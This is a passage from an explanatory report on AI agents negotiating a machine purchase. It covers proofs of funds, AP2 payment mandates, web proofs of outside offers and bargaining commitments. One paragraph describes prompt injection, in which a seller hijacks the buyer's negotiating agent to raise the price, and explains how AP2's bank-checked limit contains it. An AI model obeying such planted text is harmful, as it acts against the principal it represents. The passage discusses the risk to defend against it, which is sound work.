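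A tax office or central bank that received data from every bank could fill many of the gaps. Li (2021), in *Mechanism design with financially constrained agents and costly verification*, works out how an authority should check people's budgets when each check costs money. In Li's model, the authority inspects some of the people who report low budgets and penalizes those it catches lying. It doesn't inspect people who report high budgets, because nobody gains by pretending to be rich.

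In the milling machine example, a buyer that passes for one with only $70,000 gains $15,000. If the penalty for lying were $100,000, inspecting 15% of the buyers that made this claim would remove the gain. At $2,000 an inspection, that averages $300 per claim. But Li assumes that an inspection always reveals the true budget. If inspectors found hidden money only half the time, they would have to inspect 30% of claimants, and more inspections would not help if the money were in a country that sent them no data. A brother's spoken promise to lend $20,000 would not appear in any registry either.

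### Why debts are easier to cap than assets

Cryptographers have found a way to support one kind of "at most" claim, about what a company owes. A Bitcoin exchange holds coins for its customers, and one that has lost some of them may hide the loss by understating its debts. The exchange Mt. Gox collapsed after losing more than $450 million in customer assets. Dagher, Bünz and colleagues (2015), in *Provisions*, designed a proof that an exchange holds enough to pay everyone, without revealing its total holdings or any customer's balance:

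1. The exchange publishes a Pedersen commitment to each customer's balance, with a range proof that no balance is negative. Otherwise it could invent a customer with a balance of minus $1 million and shrink its debts.
2. Anyone can multiply the commitments together. The product is a commitment to the sum of the balances, which is the exchange's total debt.
3. Each customer privately checks that the commitment in the list contains the right balance.
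4. The exchange commits to the total in the Bitcoin addresses whose private keys it knows, and proves that this total covers the debt. It hides its addresses among many others.

Step 3 makes the cap on debts believable. If an exchange with two million customers leaves out 1,000 of them, and 1% of all customers check at random, the chance that nobody notices is below one in 20,000 by Dagher and colleagues' formula. If the exchange leaves out only 100 customers, the chance rises to about 37%. Customers have to do the checking, preferably with software that the exchange did not write.

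Nobody has the same reason to check that the workshop has listed all its assets. A customer whose balance is missing from the list of debts stands to lose money, but the second bank loses nothing when the workshop leaves out its account there. Dagher and colleagues explain that an exchange with a surplus could conceal it by leaving an address out of the proof of assets or by adding fake customers to the list of debts. The workshop could similarly leave out its account at the second bank and have a friendly supplier send it an invoice for $30,000 that neither of them expects it to pay.

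### Who controls an account?

Public ledgers such as Bitcoin's do not supply the complete record that banks lack. Anyone can look up the balance of any address, but the ledger does not list who owns it, so the workshop could leave some of its addresses out. Even a full list would not prove how much the workshop has to spend, because cryptography can show that someone is able to use a private key, but not whose money the key controls.

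People usually assume that each key belongs to one person, since anyone who shared a key could lose everything to the person they shared it with. Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues (2024), in *Liquefaction*, built a wallet that removes this danger. An enclave creates the private key and never reveals it. When a user asks it to sign a payment, the enclave checks rules on who may sign what and in which circumstances. Austgen and colleagues call such a key encumbered. Several people can use one address without being able to steal from each other, and the ledger contains no direct sign of the arrangement.

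The workshop could use this to look poor. It sends $70,000 in cryptocurrency to an address that supposedly belongs to a steel supplier, and the seller sees on the ledger that the money has gone. But an enclave holds the address's key, under a rule that lets the workshop spend the money again from Friday. Austgen and colleagues describe a similar fraud, in which an owner sends funds to a supposed thief but secretly keeps access to them. In their prototype, creating a set of rules cost about five cents.

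*Complete Knowledge* (Kelkar, Babel and colleagues, 2024) proposes a defence called a proof of complete knowledge, which shows that someone has had full, unrestricted access to a key. After that, no enclave can be guaranteed to be the key's only holder, so its rules no longer bind anyone. *DAO Decentralization* (2023) notes that a wallet which correctly enforces such rules can't produce this proof, because its guarantees end if the key ever leaks.

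The seller could therefore ask the steel supplier for such a proof. If the supplier provided one, it would be free to keep the $70,000, and the workshop would have to trust it to return the money. That risk would deter a workshop that had hired a stranger to pose as the supplier, but not one that had used the owner's brother. The proof also doesn't show that only one person has the key, since anyone who has seen the key can copy it. And the seller can't ask for proofs about addresses it doesn't know exist.

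### When a maximum is believable

Some buyers can make a maximum believable because they must decide their spending in public. Suppose the buyer is a public college whose council has voted $70,000 for a milling machine, in a published budget that staff may not exceed without another vote. The seller can read the figure, which the council chose before the talks began. Raising it would take a public meeting and perhaps two months. The seller has little reason to care whether the college owns buildings worth millions, because the college's negotiator can't spend them on a machine. A grant that pays only for listed equipment up to a stated sum can have the same effect, provided the college can't add to it from other funds.

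A published maximum also helps anyone who wants to push the price up to it. The seller would have split the difference with this buyer at $65,000, but may now ask for the full $70,000. Rival bidders can use the figure too. ConstitutionDAO raised money publicly to bid for a copy of the US Constitution and lost the auction, which Austgen and colleagues blame on the public fundraising.

### An honest buyer with little money

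A seller mostly wants to prove that it has at least one good alternative, so the difficulty of proving a maximum mainly affects buyers, and it harms honest buyers most. Suppose a second workshop also values the machine at $100,000 but has only $70,000 and cannot borrow. If the seller believed this, the two would settle at $65,000, and the seller would gain $5,000. If the seller holds out for $80,000, it gains $20,000 from each buyer that was bluffing and nothing from the rest. Holding out therefore earns the seller more on average whenever more than a quarter of the buyers who claim to have only $70,000 are bluffing. The honest workshop then goes without the machine and loses the $35,000 it would have gained.

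Credit can make this deal possible. Che and Gale show that a seller may profit from offering finance to a buyer that is short of cash. The seller could propose $70,000 now and $10,000 in six months, which the honest workshop would accept if it expected to earn the money by then. A bluffing buyer could no longer use its bank balance as an excuse and would have to argue that the machine was worth less to it. The seller takes on the risk that the buyer never pays the last $10,000.

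A buyer that wants to hold the price down may do better to point to a limit on what it may offer than to discuss its wealth, much as a takeover bidder calls its price final. The owner can state in a single signed document, "Our agent may not agree to more than $75,000." This describes only the agent's authority, so a hidden account at a second bank would not make it false, though the extra money would make the limit easier to raise.

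## What does a signed mandate prove about an agent's authority?

A mandate is a document that a principal signs to state what its agent may agree to or spend. The workshop's owner could sign one that lets the holder of a certain key buy this milling machine from this seller for up to $90,000, until six o'clock on Tuesday. When the agent accepts a price, it presents the mandate and signs the terms of the deal with its own private key. The seller checks both signatures and compares the deal with the mandate's limits.

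The agent's key stops a thief from using a copy of the mandate, but it does not tie the mandate to one running agent, because the workshop could run several copies of the agent with the same key. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) conclude in *AI Identity* that nobody can enforce uniqueness without a link to hardware. An enclave could supply that link by creating the key itself and never exporting it.

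### A purchase under AP2

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, is a set of open rules for purchases by AI agents. It splits the owner's permission into two documents, which go to different parties.

| Document | What it would contain for the milling machine | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Checkout Mandate | The machine and the seller | The seller |
| Payment Mandate | The $90,000 limit, the payee and the means of payment | The workshop's bank or wallet, the payment network and the seller's payment processor |

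Each mandate is "open" while it states only limits, and "closed" once the agent has tied it to one deal. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the current specification, allows an agent to buy while its principal is away. For the milling machine, the purchase would go like this:

1. The agent drafts an open Checkout Mandate and an open Payment Mandate. Both contain its public key, and the second contains a hash of the first.
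2. A "trusted surface", which is a screen that ordinary code controls instead of a language model, shows the limits to the owner. The owner approves them, perhaps with a fingerprint, and the surface signs both mandates.
3. The two agents bargain and settle on $80,000. The seller signs a checkout, which records the machine and the price.
4. The workshop's agent creates closed mandates that contain a hash of this checkout, and signs them with its own key.
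5. It sends the open and closed Payment Mandates to the workshop's bank. The bank checks that $80,000 is within the limit and returns a payment token for this purchase.
6. The agent sends the token and the Checkout Mandates to the seller, which checks that the deal covers the machine the owner approved.
7. The seller's payment processor checks the token against the checkout and completes the payment. The seller and the processor return signed receipts.

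AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives an example in which an agent with a $200 limit buys sneakers for $199, using a permission from its owner that lasts one hour. The documentation lists cards as the first supported payment method and real-time bank transfers as a later one, so the protocol is not well suited to buying an $80,000 machine today.

AP2 treats every language model as a potential attacker because its designers think nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which someone plants text that overrides a model's instructions. A negotiating agent is especially exposed, since its counterpart writes half the conversation. A seller that hijacked the workshop's agent could raise the price to $90,000, which is $10,000 more than an even split, but the bank would refuse to pay more than $90,000.

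### Stewards and rival schemes

On 28 April 2026, the FIDO Alliance (2026), the industry group behind passkeys, announced that it would develop standards for agent payments from two contributions, Google's AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the working group. Google announced version 0.2 of AP2 at the same time in *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*. In July, the software company Lumar (2026) still rated AP2 as in early pilots and knew of no verified production use by an outside company.

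Mastercard developed Verifiable Intent with Google. Nishant Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, says that AP2 defines how the parties communicate a user's permission, while Verifiable Intent turns that permission into evidence that banks, card networks and merchants can each check. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* describes the specification as draft version 0.1. According to The Paypers' *Mastercard introduces Verifiable Intent co-developed with Google*, the framework is also meant for business procurement, which is closer to the milling machine example than the sneakers example is.

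Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, from October 2025, deals mainly with an agent's identity. The agent signs its web requests with a key that merchants can look up, so a merchant can check whether Visa has approved the agent and whether it is there to buy or only to browse. That would help the seller decide whether to talk to the workshop's agent, but the signature doesn't show what spending limits the workshop's owner has set. *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (McConvey, 2026) reports on a joint effort by the three companies, so the schemes may end up working together.

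Tobin South and colleagues proposed a more general design in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025). It extends OAuth and OpenID Connect, the standards that let people log in to one website with an account from another. One token identifies the user, a second identifies the agent, and a third records what the user has delegated to the agent. The third token could cover actions that involve no payment, such as agreeing to a delivery date or signing a confidentiality agreement.

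### What the seller can rely on

If every check in the AP2 purchase succeeds, the seller has good evidence that the workshop authorised an $80,000 purchase of this machine. The workshop could hardly claim afterwards that its agent had acted without permission. The main use of a mandate in a negotiation is to let the seller stop looking for other buyers without waiting for the workshop's owner to confirm the deal.

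The evidence still depends on whoever collected the owner's consent. AP2 lets the company that supplies the agent sign the mandate with its own key after the owner approves. The seller then has to trust that the company asked the owner and kept the key away from the agent. The seller also needs to know that the person who approved the mandate is authorised to buy for the firm. An apprentice could approve a mandate with a phone and a fingerprint, so for a large purchase the seller might want an extract from the company register or a letter from the directors.

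A mandate shows much less about what the workshop might do next. The owner could sign a new mandate for $95,000 at any time. A second agent with a different key could already hold a $90,000 mandate for a rival machine, and the workshop could drop this deal as soon as that agent succeeded. AP2 forbids an agent from closing two overlapping deals under one mandate and lets payment companies reject the second deal, but it doesn't stop an owner from signing two mandates.

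A shared register could reveal some of these duplicates. EMVCo, which manages the technical standards for payment cards, published a draft framework in 2026 for services that would record what a consumer has authorised and track cumulative budgets. The owner could avoid such a register by paying for the second machine with an ordinary bank transfer.

### Why a visible ceiling costs money

A sensible owner does not authorise an agent to pay more than the machine is worth to the workshop. A seller that sees a $90,000 ceiling can therefore infer that the workshop's reservation price is at least $90,000, but not how much higher it might be.

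The seller can now demand $90,000, knowing that the agent could accept immediately. At that price the workshop would gain $10,000, half of what it would gain at $80,000. If the seller seems ready to end the negotiation, the agent may accept that price.

The workshop might try to exploit this by having its owner sign two mandates, one for $75,000 for the agent to show and one for $90,000 for it to keep in reserve. But any buyer can sign a low mandate and replace it within minutes, so the seller has no more reason to believe the $75,000 limit than if the agent had simply stated it. The seller would have more reason to believe it if raising the limit were slow or expensive, as it was for the college that needed a council vote.

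If the agent hides its ceiling altogether, the seller may spend two days bargaining without knowing that the agent has no authority to pay even $60,000.

### Proving only the agreed price

The agent can avoid most of this dilemma by proving only that the agreed price is within its authority. The owner signs a commitment to the ceiling, and once the two sides settle on $80,000, the agent gives a range proof that the ceiling is at least that high. The seller learns that the ceiling is at least $80,000, which it could have guessed from the agent's acceptance.

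A seller that could ask about one figure after another would soon find the agent's ceiling, just as it could find a bank balance, so the agent should attach proofs only to its own offers. If it offers $72,000 with a proof that it may pay that much, the seller can accept immediately and learns nothing about the ceiling beyond what the offer implies.

This also makes wasted talks less likely. A first offer of $62,000 with a proof shows that the agent can pay more than the seller's $60,000 minimum. The agent could instead show a mandate that names the machine but leaves out the price, which would prove that the owner is interested. AP2 has no step for this, since the parties that check mandates always receive closed ones.

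AP2 partly implements this solution by sending the price limit to the payment companies instead of the seller. But whoever checks the limit can still see it, and AP2 allows one company to play several roles, so a seller that processes its own payments could see the $90,000 figure. The price of this machine is fixed by then, but the seller would remember the figure when the workshop came back for a lathe.

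Developers could add a hidden ceiling to AP2 as a new type of limit. The specification permits new types but requires software to reject any limit it does not recognise, so the bank and the payment processor would have to support range proofs before the workshop could use a hidden ceiling.

A proof of authority, like a proof of funds, gives the seller no reason to accept a lower price.

### Cancelling a mandate

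Suppose the owner signs the mandate on Monday morning and a big customer cancels an order that night. At eight on Tuesday morning, the owner decides not to buy the machine and messages the agent. If the agent misses the message and accepts a price of $80,000 at nine, the mandate still has a valid signature and has not expired.

AP2 mainly relies on short expiry times. It also recommends that the agent's software let users manage their active mandates, but defines no standard way for the owner to tell a seller that a mandate has been cancelled. If each mandate lasted an hour, as in the sneaker example, the owner would have to approve sixteen over two eight-hour days, and might have stopped reading the limits by the last one. Ryan Galluzzo of NIST, the US standards agency, warns of "consent exhaustion" in Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* (2026).

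The owner can also ask the bank to refuse the payment token, which keeps the money in the account, but the workshop may still owe the seller $80,000. Under ordinary agency law, a principal who privately withdraws an agent's authority can still be bound to a counterpart who had good reason to think the authority continued. The owner's safest course is to tell the seller directly.

Cancelling a mandate becomes harder when agents delegate to other agents. The workshop's agent might authorize an agent that specializes in machine tools to spend up to $85,000. In InterSAGE, the protocol from Zou and colleagues, each party in the chain signs limits that can only become narrower, so the specialist could never gain authority to pay $95,000. But if the owner cancels the first mandate, the specialist's must lapse too. Zou and colleagues list the lack of this cascading cancellation among the causes of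 abuse in today's systems. AP2's scope excludes delegation between agents.

### What did the owner mean?

An agent can stay within every limit in its mandate and still buy something its principal did not want. Suppose the principal asks for "a good machine, under $90,000 all in" and approves a mandate the agent has drafted with an item number and a $90,000 limit. The agent pays $85,000 for the machine, and a haulier bills $7,000 separately, bringing the total to $92,000. The purchase still passes because AP2's price limit applies to the payment under the mandate. The agent could also give up a warranty worth $5,000 for $2,000 off the price, because none of AP2's standard limits covers warranties.

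In a dispute, signed mandates and receipts can show what the owner approved and what the agent bought, but not what the owner meant by a word like "good". American Express faces this problem with its promise to protect customers from errors by their AI agents. ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026) reports that claims may fail where the customer's intent is "subjective or non-verifiable", with "best" and "really nice" as examples. Amex's framework for recording customers' instructions had no live integrations when Amex published it in October 2026.

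South and colleagues suggest translating permissions from everyday language into rules that people can audit. For the milling machine, "good" might become "spindle tested by a named engineer within the past 30 days". This makes the permission easier to check, but the owner has to catch any mistranslation before approving it. The seller has less at stake in disputes over what a permission means, because courts generally interpret an agreement as a reasonable reader would and don't hold the owner's private wishes against a seller who could not have known them.

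### When an agent exceeds a limit the seller could not see

Suppose the ceiling stays hidden and the agent agrees to $95,000. Whether the workshop must pay depends on the doctrine of apparent authority. Under the version in the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a principal is bound when the other party reasonably believes, because of something the principal said or did, that the agent has authority.

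If the owner had written to the seller, "Our agent is handling this purchase," without mentioning a limit, the seller could probably hold the workshop to $95,000, even if the owner had privately told the agent to stop at $90,000. If the seller had seen the $90,000 ceiling, it could not reasonably have believed that the agent was authorized to pay $95,000. Showing the ceiling therefore protects the workshop legally, but it could add $10,000 to the price. If hiding the ceiling led to a $5,000 overrun in one deal out of twenty, the average loss would be much smaller, at $250 per deal.

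An agent's own claim about its authority is weak evidence of that authority. In *Armagas v Mundogas* (House of Lords, 1986), a manager said his company had approved a three-year ship charter. The company was not bound, because the other side knew such a deal went beyond his usual authority and had only his word for the approval. A seller that relies on an AI agent's message "I can go up to $100,000" takes a similar risk.

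Speakers on a panel covered by Biometric Update pointed out that lawyers developed these rules for human representatives. In most US states, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act lets two computer programs form a contract even if no person reviews the terms, but it leaves open some questions about a program that exceeds its instructions. Otsuka and colleagues found no jurisdiction with a liability framework for autonomous AI agents. A human agent who overspent might have to compensate the workshop, but software has no money of its own, so the workshop would have to seek compensation under its contract with the supplier.

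The workshop can reduce the uncertainty by telling the seller before the talks that no price is binding until the agent proves the price is within its mandate. If the agent then writes "We accept $95,000" and attaches no proof, the seller has little ground for treating that as a deal. The workshop can keep its ceiling hidden, and the seller knows when it can rely on the agent's acceptance.

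## Can an agent prove that it has another offer?

The seller of the milling machine could gain by convincing the workshop that it has an outside offer, one from a third party that it could take instead. How much the seller could gain depends on whether it would really take that offer.

Suppose the outside offer is $70,000. One common method treats this as the seller's fallback and splits the difference between it and the workshop's $100,000, which gives a price of $85,000. But the seller would have got $80,000 without any outside offer, so it would lose $10,000 by leaving for $70,000. A workshop that sees this can ignore the threat to leave and keep offering $80,000.

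This reasoning is called the outside option principle. An outside offer changes the price only if it is worth more to the seller than the price the two sides would otherwise reach. An $85,000 offer meets this condition, but the workshop then only has to match it. The table does not take into account the $90,000 limit on the workshop's agent.

| Outside offer | Price if the offer is a fallback | Price under the outside option principle |
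|---|---|---|
| None | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| $70,000 | $85,000 | $80,000 |
| $85,000 | $92,500 | $85,000 |
| $95,000 | $97,500 | $95,000 |

Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, tested the two predictions against each other and found that the outside option principle performed well by comparison. Dufwenberg, Servátka and Vadovič (2016), in *Honesty and Informal Agreements*, compared similar rules, which they call "split-the-difference" and "deal-me-out", for agreements that people keep out of honesty but are tempted to break. A version of deal-me-out that allows for temptation clearly performed best. Neither experiment tested AI agents, which might make concessions in response to a $70,000 offer that a careful bargainer would ignore.

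The fallback method fits better when talks may collapse even though both sides want a deal. If the workshop's bank might freeze the purchase tomorrow, the seller would sometimes end up with the $70,000 offer, so even that offer would strengthen the seller's position.

If the workshop would match an $85,000 offer but not beat it, an honest seller gets $85,000 even if it can't prove the offer exists, because it can sell to the rival bidder. Proof mainly helps the workshop, which might otherwise disbelieve the claim and lose the machine. A seller that invents the offer gains $5,000 if the workshop believes it.

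The workshop can use an outside offer too. If a dealer would sell it an equivalent machine for $75,000, it would gain $25,000 by buying from the dealer, compared with $20,000 by paying this seller $80,000. The seller then has to come down to $75,000 to match the dealer. The seller's agent can look up the dealer's price if it is public, but a private bid for the seller's machine is harder to check.

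### An offer that the rival signs

The simplest evidence is an offer digitally signed by the rival bidder. It would state the machine's serial number, the price, any conditions and an expiry date. The workshop's agent checks the signature with the rival's public key, which it should get from someone other than the seller.

The seller may not want to reveal the other bidder's name or exact price. With a zero-knowledge proof, it could show only that a registered dealer signed an offer of at least $85,000. But hiding the name would also stop the workshop from finding out that the dealer is the seller's cousin.

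Few machine dealers sign their offers, but most mail servers automatically sign outgoing messages under a standard called DKIM. The signature covers the text and the sender's address, and anyone can check it with a key that the sender's domain publishes. A signed email from a dealer's own domain is therefore good evidence that the dealer's mail server sent it, but one from a free webmail address shows only that someone with an account sent it. The seller has to hand over the original message file, because ordinary forwarding removes the signature.

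### Proving what a website showed

Suppose instead that the offer appears on the seller's private page at an online marketplace for machinery. A screenshot is easy to edit, and a recording of the encrypted connection can be faked too. TLSNotary's *Zero-knowledge ≠ trustless* (2026) explains that a website and its visitor use the same secret key to authenticate their messages. The seller could therefore write a false page and authenticate it with that key. To prevent this, a second party has to take part in the session while it happens.

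A web proof, also called zkTLS, adds this witness without any change to the website. Zhang, Maram and colleagues (2019), in *DECO*, designed the first version that worked with modern TLS and needed no trusted hardware. With the workshop's agent as the witness, it would go like this:

1. The workshop's agent specifies the request and the statement it wants proved, here that the machine's page shows an offer of at least $85,000.
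2. The two agents connect to the marketplace together, as if they were one browser. Each gets a share of the key that authenticates messages, while the marketplace has the whole key.
3. They jointly compute the request. The seller's agent doesn't reveal its password to the workshop's agent.
4. The marketplace replies. The seller's agent passes on the reply in encrypted form, which commits it to the content.
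5. The workshop's agent reveals its share of the key, so the seller's agent can check the reply but can no longer alter it.
6. The seller's agent gives a zero-knowledge proof that the reply is authentic and contains the offer.

The seller's agent cannot forge a reply because it doesn't have the whole key until it has handed the reply over.

A small example shows how the two agents can share a secret in step 2. It uses powers of 2 and keeps only remainders after division by 23. The marketplace picks the secret number 3 and publishes 2³ = 8. The workshop's agent picks 4 and sends the seller's agent 2⁴ = 16. The seller's agent picks 5 and computes 2⁵ = 32, which leaves a remainder of 9. It multiplies 9 by 16 to get 144, which leaves a remainder of 6, and sends 6 to the marketplace.

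The marketplace computes 6³ = 216, which leaves 9 when divided by 23. This remainder is the secret from which TLS derives its keys. The seller's agent can compute only 8⁵, which leaves 16, and the workshop's agent only 8⁴, which leaves 2. Multiplying these remainders gives 32, which also leaves 9. Instead of multiplying them openly, the agents use two-party computation, a method of computing a joint result without revealing the inputs, to turn them into shares of the key. DECO does the same with elliptic curves and far larger numbers.

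The seller could still quote the page out of context. Zhang and colleagues describe a bank customer who sends customer service a message containing a false balance, views the message in the same session and reveals only that line. The seller could likewise type "highest offer: $85,000" into the marketplace's message box. To rule this out, the seller's agent has to prove where on the page the figure appears.

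### Who has to witness the session?

Both negotiating agents are online, so the workshop's agent can witness the session itself and doesn't have to trust anyone else to do it. The result is convincing only to the workshop, because an outsider can't rule out that the two agents invented the session together.

A seller that wants to show its offer to five buyers can use a notary, a separate witness that signs a statement about the session. Each buyer must trust the notary not to collude with the seller. The buyers can reduce this risk by requiring statements from several independent notaries. *VET Your Agent* (2025) applies web proofs with a notary to AI agents that use remote services.

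The open-source project TLSNotary also offers a faster method, described in its *Introducing Proxy Mode* (2026). The workshop's agent passes encrypted traffic between the seller's agent and the marketplace, and records it without being able to read it. The seller's agent then proves what the recorded traffic contained. This works only if nobody has redirected the workshop's connection to a fake marketplace. The marketplace may also block the connection if the workshop's agent runs in a data centre.

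TLSNotary's *Proxy mode benchmarks* (2026) reports 14.5 seconds for the joint computation and 1.6 seconds for proxy mode, with a small page over a home cable connection. Saving about 13 seconds in two days of talks gives the workshop little reason to accept proxy mode's extra assumption.

*πCreds* (2026) reports that several web-proof systems are already in production. TLSNotary released its first beta on 14 November 2026 and was still working toward general availability. In May, a roadmap from PSE, the group that develops TLSNotary, listed support for TLS 1.3, the newest version of TLS, as paused. EthSystems' *zk-TLS* notes that without this support, TLSNotary can't be used with websites that accept only TLS 1.3.

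Software flaws can also make cryptographic proofs unreliable. PageSigner, an older tool based on an earlier TLSNotary protocol, had a flaw, discovered in July 2023, that let users create arbitrary proofs. The TLSNotary project warns people not to trust any proof made with PageSigner.

The marketplace doesn't have to agree to this or even know about it, but Zhang and colleagues warn that users who break a website's terms of service risk civil penalties.

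### Letting an enclave read the offer

An enclave can do the same job faster. The seller's agent encrypts its login details for the enclave, which fetches the page, checks the offer and signs a report. Town Crier, which introduced this approach, took about 0.6 seconds on a task similar to one that took DECO about 14 seconds.

TLSNotary's *Where does your trust live?* (2026) describes how Peer, a service for exchanging ordinary money for cryptocurrency, recently switched to this method. Peer moved its payment checks from web proofs to an Amazon Nitro enclave, which cut the time they take from about thirty seconds to less than one. TLSNotary promotes web proofs but concedes that the enclave makes false confirmations harder. Before the switch, Peer alone held the signing key, so a single compromised operator could have approved a payment that never happened. TLSNotary objects that users' login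 details now leave their devices.

This matters to the seller because its login gives access to the whole account, including its messages to other bidders. If the workshop ran the enclave and broke its isolation, it could read all of those messages. As with the attested agents, an unrelated cloud company would be a safer operator than either side. TLSNotary also suggests running the web-proof witness inside an enclave, which makes the witness harder to corrupt and keeps the login with the user.

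An enclave can also run a model that interprets an offer spread over a long correspondence. In *πCreds*, one attestation covers both the fetching of private web data and a machine-learning model's interpretation of it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* proposes a similar combination for loan applications, in which the lender would learn only the model's decision.

The seller could let a model in an enclave read its emails with the rival and report "a written offer of at least $85,000 for the machine alone, open until Friday". The workshop would then have to rely on the model's judgement, and a rival working with the seller could write emails to mislead the model.

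### Why a genuine offer may not be sincere

All these methods establish what someone wrote or what a website showed. As EthSystems explains, if the website supplies false data, the record is valid but its content is wrong. A marketplace will usually store any bid a user enters.

Suppose the seller's cousin opens an account and bids $85,000. The page showing the bid is genuine and passes every check. If the workshop matches the bid, the seller gains $5,000. If the workshop refuses, the cousin withdraws and the seller tries to go back to $80,000. The workshop has hard evidence that someone has made an offer, but not that this person would pay, so the bid is as much cheap talk as the seller's own claim would be.

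A sincere bidder may also change its mind. It can usually withdraw an offer until the seller accepts. However, under the Uniform Commercial Code, the sales law of nearly every US state, a merchant can bind itself for up to three months by signing a promise to keep an offer open.

Suppose the seller would get only its $60,000 minimum if the rival withdrew. If the $85,000 offer had an even chance of going through, it would be worth $72,500 on average, less than a certain $80,000 from the workshop. The seller should prefer the rival's offer only if its chance of going through is above 80%.

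The rival's offer may also cover more than the machine. If its $85,000 includes tooling worth $8,000, the rival is offering $77,000 for the machine, less than the workshop's $80,000. The seller could hide this by revealing only the price, so the workshop should ask to see all the terms, with the bidder's name removed if necessary.

A web proof can also be out of date. A proof from Monday doesn't show that the offer was still open on Tuesday. The workshop's agent can ask for a new proof just before it raises its price, but even that may show an expired offer if the marketplace still displays it.

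The rival may have asked the seller to keep its bid private, because a workshop that knows of the bid can match it. Hiding the rival's name doesn't prevent this, since the workshop only needs to know that the bid is "at least $85,000". But if the seller keeps the bid secret, the workshop can't distinguish it from a seller that has no other bid. Bidders could state in each offer whether the seller may show it to others. The workshop's agent should do this too, since the seller can use its $80,000 offer to push up the rival's price.

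### Putting money behind the offer

The workshop could insist on a binding offer with a deposit. The rival would promise to buy the machine for $85,000 at any time until Friday and place $8,500 in escrow. The seller would normally keep the deposit if the rival backed out. This protects the seller from an unreliable bidder but doesn't deter the cousin, because the seller would never claim his deposit.

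The deposit therefore has to go to someone outside the scheme. It could go to the workshop if the workshop declines to match the rival offer and the rival then fails to buy the machine. If the workshop matches a sham offer, the seller and the cousin gain $5,000. If it declines, they lose $8,500, even if the seller can still get $80,000 from the workshop afterwards. On average, the scheme makes money only if the workshop declines less than about 37% of the time.

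But if the offer is real, standing aside loses the workshop the $15,000 it would have gained by matching it. The cousin could also complete the purchase and secretly get his money back from the seller.

An honest rival has little reason to accept such terms. Interest on the deposit is only about $8 for a week at 5%. The promise to buy costs more, because the rival can't safely buy another machine before Friday. If there is a one-in-ten chance that an equivalent machine will turn up for $75,000, the promise costs the rival $1,000 on average.

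The rival also gets little in return, because the workshop will match the offer if it wants the machine at that price. The rival therefore wins mainly when the workshop has decided that the machine isn't worth $85,000, perhaps after inspecting it. The seller could compensate the rival, as sellers in US bankruptcy sales often do by promising the first bidder a fee if someone outbids it. But if the bidder is the cousin, the fee only moves money within the seller's family.

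Auction law gives buyers a remedy for sham bids. The text published by the New York State Senate lets a buyer cancel the purchase, or take the goods at the last good-faith bid, if the seller bid on its own goods or arranged for someone else to, without having given notice that it might. If honest bidding stopped at $78,000 and the cousin then pushed the workshop up to $88,000, the workshop could probably have the machine for $78,000, but it would first have to find out about the cousin. The rule doesn't apply to forced sales. Any bidder may withdraw a bid until the auctioneer announces that the sale is complete.

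In private talks, the workshop would have to rely on the general law of fraud. In *Kabatchnick v Hanover-Elm Building Corp* (1952), the highest court of Massachusetts allowed a tenant to sue a landlord for falsely claiming to have a higher offer. If the cousin had signed his offer, the workshop could show a court a document with his name and the date on it. This gives the workshop another reason to insist on knowing who the bidder is.

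### Proving that there is no better offer

The seller may want to prove the opposite, that nobody has offered more than $85,000. The workshop might not want to spend two days bargaining if a $95,000 bid could end the talks at any moment.

The seller's agent could prove that the marketplace lists no higher bid, but that would not rule out an offer made by email or telephone, or one made tomorrow. The workshop had the same difficulty showing that it had no money beyond the account in its credential.

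The seller can instead sign a promise not to sell to anyone else before Friday. If the seller breaks the promise, the workshop can claim damages, but the promise doesn't show that no better offer exists.

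## Does a provable commitment to walk away give bargaining power?

A party that binds itself to a price can change the outcome, whereas a seller that promises not to deal with anyone else leaves the price open. An even split of the surplus on the milling machine gives each side $20,000. Suppose the workshop made itself unable to pay more than $65,000, and the seller knew it. The seller would do better to accept $65,000 and gain $5,000 than to refuse and gain nothing. The workshop would then gain $35,000.

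The workshop could do this without deceiving anyone. The economist Schelling (1956) gave the classic account of the tactic in *An Essay on Bargaining*, where he wrote that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". In his example, a buyer wants to pay $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. At any higher price he would gain less than $4,000 from the purchase, so the forfeit would leave him worse off than not buying. A seller who has seen the bet can only take $16,000 or keep the house.

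Schelling's essay became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he recalls having the idea in graduate school while reading reviews of a book on game theory, then seeing it at work during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations. He thought it remarkable that people and governments had no simple, universal way to bind themselves. An attested program looks as if it might provide one.

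### An agent that refuses anything above $65,000

The workshop could put a small program in an enclave, give it the agent's signing key, and have it refuse to sign any contract above $65,000. Unlike the $90,000 limit, this cap belongs in the measured settings, because the seller has to see it. For the cap to work, the seller must learn of it in time, the workshop must be unable to undo it, and the two sides must have no other way to make a deal.

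Attestation lets the workshop send its report before anyone has named a price, and the seller's nonce shows that the report is fresh. But the seller may have bound itself to a minimum price before the report arrives. Schelling describes two bargainers who send each other offers by post, with each offer binding once signed. Each may sign before the other's letter arrives, and then neither can accept what the other demands. Software agents face the same risk, though the delay between committing and telling the other side is shorter.

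But the workshop can easily undo the cap. If the seller holds out for $80,000, the workshop's owner has to choose between no machine and a gain of $20,000. He can switch the agent off and start another with a higher cap within a few minutes. A seller that foresees this will hold out. Moving the enclave to an unrelated cloud company doesn't help, because customers can stop the machines they rent.

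The commitments in Schelling's own examples are more binding because the negotiator can't reverse them alone, whereas the workshop's owner can replace a program without anyone's consent. In one example, a board authorizes a buyer's agent to pay up to $16,000 and then cannot meet again for several months. In another, union leaders persuade their members that a $2 wage is within reach, so the employer can see that the leaders would lose their posts if they accepted $1.60.

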